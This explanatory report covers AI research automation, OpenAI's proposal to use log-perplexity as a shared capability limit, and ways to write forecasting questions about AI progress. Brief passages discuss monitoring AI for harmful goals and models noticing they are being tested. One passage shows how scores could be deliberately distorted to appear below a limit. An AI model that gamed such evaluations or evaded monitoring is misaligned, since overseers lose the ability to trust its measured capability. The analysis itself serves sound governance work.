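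The threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, Anthropic plans at this stage to keep extensive records of AI development, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models have acquired harmful goals. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but will not promise to take those alone.

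### Will the acceleration sustain itself?

A one-time doubling of the pace of AI research would leave everyone less time to plan. A feedback loop would have much larger effects, because each generation of AI would speed up work on the next. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such a loop could compress years of progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

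If AI systems could match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs. Under the formula used earlier, a thousandfold increase in labour would speed up progress tenfold, even with no increase in compute.

Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends on the *returns to research effort*, *r*. This is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. More efficient AI supplies more research labour, but discoveries also become harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the extra labour more than makes up for this difficulty and progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, the pace stays constant, and if *r* is below 1, progress slows down.

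A worked example shows how sensitive the result is. It assumes that AI does all the research, that extra AI researchers don't duplicate one another's work, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months.

| Returns to effort | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.8 | 4.8 months | 5.7 months | 6.7 months |
| *r* = 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
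| *r* = 1.5 | 3.2 months | 2.5 months | 2 months |

If *r* is 1.5, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Chan, Winter and colleagues reach a similar figure using estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who studied historical data on three areas of AI research and found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. At ten times the current pace, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

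These estimates come from a period when companies increased both staff and computing. In a loop driven by software alone, computing stays fixed while AI labour grows. If progress depends on labour to the power 1/3, the relevant value of *r* falls to a third of the estimate, or between 0.4 and 0.63. The loop would then fade after an initial burst, though a burst that sped up progress several times over would still be a serious matter for a government.

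The main question is therefore whether better software can make up for a shortage of chips. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, each improvement in efficiency lets them run more experiments on the same hardware, and the loop may continue. If they have to test ideas at nearly the scale of the largest models, experiments will need more compute as those models grow. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that a software-driven explosion appears impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of training runs, but they consider the evidence on whether it does to be mixed.

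Other limits could also slow AI research. Training runs can take three months or more, and waiting for them would slow even a perfect researcher, although developers can improve an existing model through further training. Some areas may run out of useful data. A program can quickly check answers in mathematics and coding, but biology often requires slow real-world experiments. A few tasks that AI can't do might also limit the overall speed-up, as in the calculation where 20 percent of the work limited it to a factor of five.

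Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the level needed to set off explosive self-improvement, though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. They cite *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues. Their conclusion is more cautious than thezvi's reading of METR's results, in which a simple extrapolation leads to fully self-improving AI in less than a year.

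METR's assessment supports expecting further acceleration, but it doesn't support that extrapolation. METR found no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident that its latest view was right. A limit that hasn't yet slowed research at twice the old pace could also become severe at five times the old pace.

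The case for a self-sustaining loop currently rests on a plausible mechanism, uncertain estimates of *r* and about a year of faster progress at one company. This is enough evidence to take the possibility seriously, but not to predict when it might happen. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that better estimates would require data from inside the companies, especially on how they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. If a company increased its AI labour several times while its experimental computing barely grew, the change in its pace of progress would directly test the exponent behind much of the disagreement.

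## Prediction loss as a shared yardstick

Most measures of progress inside AI companies depend on someone's judgement, such as a researcher's guess about how much time AI saved. In November 2026 OpenAI published a series of scores that a computer can calculate directly from a model's output. The scores measure the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, which researchers call *log-perplexity* or *cross-entropy loss*. Developers have long used this measure to track their own training runs, and OpenAI now proposes that the whole industry use it to agree on limits.

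### How to calculate log-perplexity

A language model reads text one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, researchers give it text that it has not seen in training and note the probability it gave to each token that actually occurred. They take the negative logarithm of each of these probabilities and average the results:

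log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a model has read the start of a line of code, `for i in`, and the next three tokens are `range`, `(` and `n`.

| Token that occurred | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| `(` | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| `n` | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The three logarithms add up to 2.23, so the log-perplexity is 0.74. Perplexity is e^0.74, or 2.1, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Confident mistakes raise log-perplexity sharply. If the model had given `n` a probability of only 0.01, its log-perplexity would have been 1.74.

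Small differences in log-perplexity matter because they add up across tokens. If one model scores 0.91 and another 0.76, the second gives a typical passage of 100 tokens a probability about 3 million times as high (e^15).

### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He describes AI development as mainly training a compressor, then using methods such as reinforcement learning to draw out abilities it already has. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. At a log-perplexity of 0.91, a million tokens would fit into about 164 kilobytes, and at 0.76 into about 137. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team already preferred loss to task benchmarks.

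Pachocki mainly argues that benchmarks are useful only for a limited time. Most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-2, and by GPT-4, models had largely saturated the tests from GPT-2's time. He expects progress in pre-training to remain informative for longer, and to come before new abilities that nobody is testing for yet.

OpenAI measured its models on its internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this code as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. The scores are for *base models*, the models that pre-training produces.

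| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | A later model, unnamed | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Future models | Unknown, but he expects them to be transformative |

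The mathematical results seem to have impressed Pachocki most. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when it switched to the model at 0.76. He thinks pre-training research could produce a similarly rapid series of discoveries as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring and controlling AI probably won't keep up.

Pachocki notes that the loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026, but he attributes most of the drop to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic. The two companies may really differ, or the two measures may reflect different kinds of progress.

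He proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.7 range, and how to look for flaws in the argument that such a model is safe, before anyone uses one. He also proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current auditing methods to get worse as models improve, and models to notice more often that they are being tested.

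In a follow-up, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI set out two principles: there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

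The comparison with IQ is partly misleading because IQ scores place a person relative to other people, while log-perplexity has no human reference point. A score of 0.76 therefore can't show how far a model is above or below human intelligence, the gap that OpenAI's first principle would limit.

The proposal also lacks details needed to enforce it. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

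### Nearly three years with little change

OpenAI's scores are the best available test of Pachocki's argument, and they support only part of it. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thezvi points out that the scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to about 6 hours between the same two models. According to thezvi, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A regulator who tracked only log-perplexity would have missed most of that progress.

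GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 make a similar pair. Their scores are close, but GPT-5.5 had training in reasoning that GPT-4.5 lacked.

Pachocki concedes that log-perplexity leaves out advances made after pre-training, and that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. But he would probably say that GPT-4 already had the ability to reason and that OpenAI needed time to draw it out. On this view, log-perplexity indicates a model's potential, and OpenAI took 18 months to turn GPT-4's potential into a product, from the model's release in March 2023 to the preview of the reasoning model o1 in September 2024.

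This would make log-perplexity a valuable early warning, though it would not show which ability was coming or when. The argument is also hard to disprove, because its defenders can credit the fall in loss if a new ability appears after it, and can say the ability was already latent if it appears while the loss is flat. OpenAI could test the idea by giving identical reasoning training to several base models with different losses. If the models with lower loss consistently ended up better at mathematics, the case would be much stronger. The switch to the model at 0.76 doesn't settle the question, because its post-training may have changed at the same time.

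Since GPT-5.3, the loss has been falling again. thezvi considers the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 very large, notes that OpenAI's next internal model scores better still, and takes this as more evidence that progress is accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph may be a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but considers possible. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the series, which is a separate concern.

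### The same text in different tokens

A *tokeniser* is the program that divides text into tokens. One with a larger vocabulary can use longer tokens, so the same text becomes fewer tokens, each harder to predict. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokeniser, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. It isn't clear whether the published scores correct for the change.

Suppose an old tokeniser divides a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens, and a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token. The total loss is 910. If a new tokeniser needs only 900 tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the total is still 910, but the average rises to 1.01, which makes the model look worse than GPT-3.5. A flat line between two OpenAI models could likewise hide a real improvement. The two tokenisers may differ by much less than 10 percent on OpenAI's code, but an uncorrected difference of even a few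 percent would matter to a limit set to two decimal places.

A score per byte avoids this problem, because the number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on the tokeniser:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

In the example it is 0.33 with either tokeniser.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte. Microsoft is so far the only other company to join in. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser, so the scores are directly comparable. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test data a special case and said the industry would also need other datasets.

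Differences in training data are harder to correct for. Pachocki chose code because OpenAI relies on that score most today, but he admits that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. A model trained mainly on medical literature would also score poorly on OpenAI's code, however good it was at medicine. Ordinary benchmarks share this weakness to some extent. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that models scored higher on many standard benchmarks when the words in their training data more closely matched those in the tests.

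OpenAI's test set is small, which thezvi says the company admits, so exact loss values are less reliable. Suppose a test contains 200 files, and a model's average loss varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error is 0.3 / √200, or about 0.02, so a model that scored 0.70 on one sample of files could easily score 0.68 or 0.72 on another. That spread is wider than the range in which Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities. Comparisons between models on the same files are more reliable, because a hard file is usually hard for all of them.

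### Lower loss and better answers

Models with lower loss usually do better on benchmarks, but there are exceptions. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a transformer predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong despite a very low perplexity. The paper also shows that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one.

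An invented case with ten predictions shows how this can happen. Model A is right nine times, giving the correct token a probability of 0.99, but on the tenth it gives the correct token only 0.001. Model B is right seven times with a probability of 0.6, and gives the correct token 0.4 on the other three. A's one extremely confident mistake raises its log-perplexity to 0.70, while B's is 0.63, so the less accurate model has the better score.

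In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026), the author trained small models that had lower loss on unseen text than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2. After all the models received the same kind of training in following instructions, another AI compared their answers, and GPT-2 consistently won. This casts some doubt on the idea that lower loss means greater potential, because the extra training did not bring out an advantage in the lower-loss models. But the models were tiny, and what they had learned from their different training data may explain the result.

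Loss and ability may still be strongly connected across large differences in loss. But the exceptions make it risky to treat a model at 0.76 as safer than one at 0.75, or to assume that an ability will appear at a particular loss. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point as a criticism, saying that no one on Earth had predicted it.

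The lowest possible loss is also unknown. Programmers make some choices that no model could predict, such as the name of a new variable, so the loss will never reach zero. Pachocki expects that as models approach the minimum, gains in log-perplexity will shrink, but each gain will bring a larger increase in intelligence.

The floor affects what any limit would mean. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the reducible error if the floor is 0.60 (0.06 / 0.16), but only 17 percent if it is 0.40 (0.06 / 0.36). Limits set at equal intervals might therefore allow much larger jumps in ability as they approach the floor.

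O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, welcomes publishing the scores but objects to using them as a limit. He argues that perplexity doesn't correspond closely to autonomy, tool misuse or other real-world risks, and cannot show what an agent will do once it has access to other software. He would test whether models complete tasks, respect limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't directly correspond to any task people care about, and his limits would use other measurements too. They therefore disagree mostly about how much weight to give perplexity.

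### A better proxy than compute?

Despite these faults, log-perplexity remains meaningful as training becomes more efficient, which gives it an advantage over the training compute that current laws rely on. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking in a personal capacity, considered it much better than compute alone, but was unsure whether it was exactly the right measure for slowing AI development. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for tracking progress and setting limits, and hoped other companies would publish their scores.

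Compute is still easier to know in advance than loss. A developer can forecast loss by training smaller models first, but an unexpected improvement in its methods could make the forecast wrong. However, loss falls gradually during training, so a developer can check it along the way and stop before reaching a limit, which isn't possible with a test of finished products.

A limit on pre-training loss would also encourage companies to put more effort into post-training, because the limit wouldn't count improvements made there. Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 shows how much capability they could gain that way. Any agreement would therefore need a second measure for finished models, such as tests of long tasks or of specific dangerous abilities.

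OpenAI may have had commercial motives as well as safety concerns. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that publishing the scores keeps the company in the news and makes it the reference point for its competitors. An industry standard built on OpenAI's code and tokeniser would benefit OpenAI, which is a good reason to have someone else design the test. But the scores give competitors useful information, and thezvi thanked OpenAI for publishing them despite the real disadvantage to itself.

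thezvi also called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. Anthropic's silence so far may have a legal explanation, because the quiet period after its stock-market listing lasts until 14 December. Its scores would be especially useful because the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores slightly lower than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. If Fable's base model had a higher loss than Astra's on a fair test, that would count against perplexity as a measure of overall ability, and a lower loss would count in its favour.

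### A version that outsiders could check

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published a design for a test that a regulator could run. Suleyman's score per byte would be one part of such a test. The other parts suggested here follow from the weaknesses of OpenAI's version.

The most important requirement is probably a secret test set that none of the companies owns. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes how tests end up in training data. Developers may collect a public test from the internet, the test may reuse text that was already public, or a company may store the questions that evaluators send to its model and train on them later. A common test should therefore use newly written or unpublished text. Whoever holds it should run the models on secure machines, because sending the text to a company's ordinary service could reveal it to the company.

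The text should also cover many subjects. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a public benchmark that measures how well models predict text from different domains, because a good score in one does not guarantee a good score in another. A secret version could report separate results for code, biology, law and several languages. A company that trained heavily on one subject would then score well on that subject without distorting the whole comparison.

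Evaluators would need to replace the test set regularly, and each new edition might be slightly harder or easier than the last. They could correct for this by running the same freely available model on every edition. If that model scored 0.50 bits per byte on the first edition and 0.53 on the second, they could subtract 0.03 from every model's score on the second. The correction would be approximate, since a new edition may be harder for some models than for others.

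An agreement would also have to define the base model. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the boundary between phases of training. For example, a developer could mix reasoning exercises into pre-training and disagree with an evaluator about when pre-training ended. A simple rule would be to test several saved versions from each training run and use the lowest loss.

Evaluators would also have to watch for deliberate underperformance. A developer could take 10 percent of the probability from the model's predictions and spread it evenly over the whole vocabulary. The model would still rank every token in the same order and be just as useful, but its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.105. A model at 0.70 would then score about 0.81 and appear not to have reached a limit set at 0.75. An evaluator with access to the model could detect and undo the change, but one who received only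 the final score could not.

Companies would have to let outsiders run their most valuable unreleased models, and competitors would have to agree on the test and the limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find such an agreement hard to reach. Until companies agree, a government could ask each one to report its models' loss on a fixed test of the company's own. The results wouldn't show which company was ahead, but a sudden fall in one company's loss would be a reason to ask what had changed.

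## Turning measures into forecasting questions

Governments have to plan for future AI models, but measures such as log-perplexity and time horizons describe existing ones. One option is to ask forecasters what value a measure will have on a future date. Their answers are useful only if everyone can agree afterwards on what happened, and most questions about advanced AI don't meet that condition as people first word them.

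### Rewriting a vague question

Two people could look at the same evidence in January 2029 and give opposite answers to the question "Will AI automate a significant share of AI research by the end of 2028?" One might say yes because AI writes nearly all the code, while the other might say no because people still choose every project.

Epoch AI's automation levels suit this question better than the share of code, because they cover all kinds of research task. AI leading at least half of the research (AL4 or above) can count as automating a "significant share", provided the question weights tasks by the hours they would have taken without AI.

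The question also needs a rule about reliability. Suppose a company hands 70 percent of its research to AI agents and its staff can use the results of 80 percent of that work. If only usable results count, AI has automated 56 percent of the research. If staff can use the results of only 65 percent of the agents' work, the share falls to about 46 percent and the answer changes from yes to no.

Anthropic's index is the obvious source of data, but Anthropic's own models do the rating, so the question needs an outside judge to decide the outcome. Forecasting platforms also have procedures for disputes. For example, Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, refers unclear cases to a resolution council, according to Longterm Wiki.

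Finally, the question needs a rule for what happens if the data stop. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that AI reaches the required level, and a 50 percent chance that anyone publishes the figure if it does. If missing data count as a no, the correct forecast is 30 percent, and a planner who reads this as the chance that AI reaches the level will underestimate it by half. It is better to name a substitute source and cancel the question if that source fails too.

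A version that meets these requirements might read:

> In any calendar quarter from January 2027 to December 2028, will AI systems lead at least half of the AI research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI? Work counts if it reaches AL4 or AL5 on Epoch AI's scale and staff use the result without redoing it. An outside evaluator grades a random sample of at least 500 tasks from the company's records, including failed tasks, and weights each by the hours it would have taken without AI. The evaluator must publish its central estimate by 30 June 2029. If by then no evaluator has published an estimate for 2028 and no earlier estimate has settled the question, three judges named in advance decide by majority from public evidence. If they find the evidence insufficient, the question is void.

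Even with a sample of 500, the margin of error is at least four percentage points. An estimate of 50.1 percent would resolve the forecasting question, but it wouldn't show that anything important had changed since the estimate was 49 percent.

Questions about time horizons should also specify the task suite and whether a model that METR hasn't measured can count as the best.

### What a standing panel expected

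The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions of this kind. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the panel as more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 *superforecasters*, people who did unusually well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. FRI also surveys members of the public.

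Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When the survey opened, the best 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. More than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had therefore happened before the survey closed.

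METR's chart later showed about 4 hours for the same model, which is above all three medians. Whether the experts' forecast was too low by the summer therefore depends on which reading is used, and a well-written question would specify which one counts.

The panel's answers are also hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while the median superforecaster gave 2028 and the public 2037 for the same odds. Experts may have expected progress to slow, or they may have thought harder about one question than the other.

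The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming problems, also seems to have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median forecast of 14 percent for 2026, and a model has already reached 33 percent on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The gap is large, but it doesn't prove the forecast was too low, because this earlier set may be easier or may have leaked into training data.

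These two cases make it look as if forecasters underestimate AI more often than they do. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong months before its deadline, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline arrives, so people notice the low ones first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) mention an overestimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88 percent at the end of that year, but it was 81 percent.

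FRI's question about AGI has a more basic problem, because panellists forecast whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than whether it will exist. FRI defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Suppose a panellist gives AGI a 10 percent chance by some date and expects the panel to judge correctly nine times in ten, whether or not AGI exists. Her answer should be 18 percent (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), nearly double the chance she gives AGI itself.

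The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. If these medians can be combined, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), so 2050 is not the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. That date would be in the late 2050s.

A median forecast also doesn't show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Planners should look at both before relying on a median.

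### Metaculus and an old video game

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) has been one of the most quoted forecasts of AGI. Its criteria require a "single unified software system" that can reliably pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the other requirements. The system must score at least 90 percent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, and reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play.

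In September 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* was 12 November 2027. By late July 2026, it had moved to 23 August 2028. The forecast date slipped by about nine months in those ten months, even though benchmark scores rose quickly.

The wording explains part of this. One system has to meet all four requirements, so higher scores on mathematics tests don't bring the date forward if nobody has that system play the game under the stated conditions. Developers have little commercial reason to do so, and the Loebner competition has stopped running. On a related betting market, Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against the event because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. When that market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025.

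Part of the shift is arithmetic. In September 2025, forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that the event would happen by 12 December 2025 and a 75 percent chance by June 2032. If it had not happened by July 2026, the probability on earlier dates had to move to later ones. Drawing straight lines between the published dates and removing the months that had passed gives a new median near the end of 2030. The actual median was more than two years earlier, so forecasters probably expected the remaining progress to come sooner than they had before, even though their median moved later.

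Nobody has published enough of the forecasters' reasons to say how much of the delay comes from the wording. Some forecasters may have answered the question's title without reading the criteria. The title once said "Artificial General Intelligence", as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* shows, so anyone who answered it was forecasting something much harder than an exam and a video game. Metaculus also has a stronger question, with a two-hour Turing test that includes hostile questioning. Its median in July 2026 was October 2032, four years later than the weaker question's.

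### The automated coder and AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an *automated coder* as an AI for which the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. This definition describes a large change in plain terms, but no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer what it would prefer.

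The group therefore needs a proxy. It first used METR's time horizon, although nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much the assumed horizon matters. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group, used his judgement to cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, and his median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

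In August the group added a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It assumes that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate, so

months to go = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)),

where *u* is the uplift now, *U* the uplift of an automated coder and *d* the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians were 2, 20 and 5, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. With an uplift of 1.2, the top of the range that Lifland and colleagues take from METR's trial, the date becomes May 2029. With 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, it becomes September 2027.

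After weighing several methods, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Brendan Halstead January 2029 and Eli Lifland January 2030. A headline giving only Lifland's median would omit his 80 percent range, which ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The group had a similar problem with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that 2027 was the single most likely year for the scenario's main events, not the median.

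The group has also graded that scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that numerical measures were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months and happen in December 2027. The group's preliminary figure in July was 75 percent, and in August it gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

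The overall grade depends heavily on how the grader averages the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Progress on the 80 percent time horizon was 104 percent as fast as in one trajectory from the group's model, and 66 percent as fast as in the trajectory the group originally published, which contained an error. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that AI's uplift to research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centres had raised the overall grade. The scenario's side pointed out in reply that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

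The group then changed its mind sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November. They also derived an acceleration factor of about 1.7 from METR's assessment of Anthropic, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

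All the authors now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

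Their simple extrapolations mostly point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods draw on Anthropic's staff surveys, automation levels or test scores and would share any error in them, which makes the agreement less reassuring. The 1.7 is based on METR's central guesses, which are very uncertain. The authors say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

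### A pilot on acceleration

METR had already tried to find out which results would change forecasters' minds. In a pilot with FRI, METR (2025) surveyed ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The main question was whether, before 2029, any two-year period would bring as large a relative increase in *effective compute* as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of compute used in training and the efficiency of the methods, so doubling the compute and using methods that need half as much for the same result counts as a fourfold increase.

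| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

METR concludes that results on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrinks from 12 points to 2.5, but nearly all of that comes from superforecasters changing their forecasts, and with eight experts a single answer can shift the median. Participants thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, since many already expected that by 2027.

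The extreme events included world energy use doubling or halving in a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. Both groups gave higher forecasts when supposing a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained between them. Experts tended to assume that such acceleration meant AGI and that AGI would transform energy use, while superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent this. A better measure of AI research would therefore do little to resolve their disagreement.

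The pilot also shows that unambiguous questions about acceleration are hard to write. Comparing very different models required imagining a panel of experts who would judge their economic value, and some participants still seem to have understood the definitions differently. METR calls the results only suggestive.

### Several linked questions instead of one date

A clear question can still be of little use. Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* (2025) specifies the reliability, the task suite, the developer (Google) and the size of the model. It had attracted one forecaster, whose median was July 2029. Even a good forecast would have been useful only to someone whose plans depended on Google models of that size.

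Other questions have the opposite fault: they matter but have no agreed answer. FRI asked its panel how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale that includes electricity and has the rise of humans at the top. Experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. This shows a shift in opinion, but no observation in 2040 would prove any of them right.

A single date for AGI tends to have both faults. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A ministry that planned around either date would be choosing a definition more than a forecast. Sarma and colleagues also point out that decision-makers can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether anything they do would change it. They recommend conditional questions, in which forecasters predict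 an outcome under different policies or developments.

Intermediate predictions are also useful because they can be proved wrong before the final prediction comes due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to restate Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" in a form that could be proved wrong, and sets out what would have to happen first.

A planner could link a question about capability to others about use and effects. Suppose forecasters give a 60 percent chance that AI will lead half of one company's research by mid-2028. They think the pace of AI progress has a 50 percent chance of tripling by the end of 2029 if that happens, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of tripling is then

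0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34 percent.

In mid-2028 the forecast will move to either 50 or 10 percent, and the planner will know which well before the acceleration shows up in data. Another indicator that would move the forecast only to 35 or 32 percent would hardly be worth paying to track. Forecasters should give these conditional answers in advance, since people who already know the result may adjust their reasoning to fit it.

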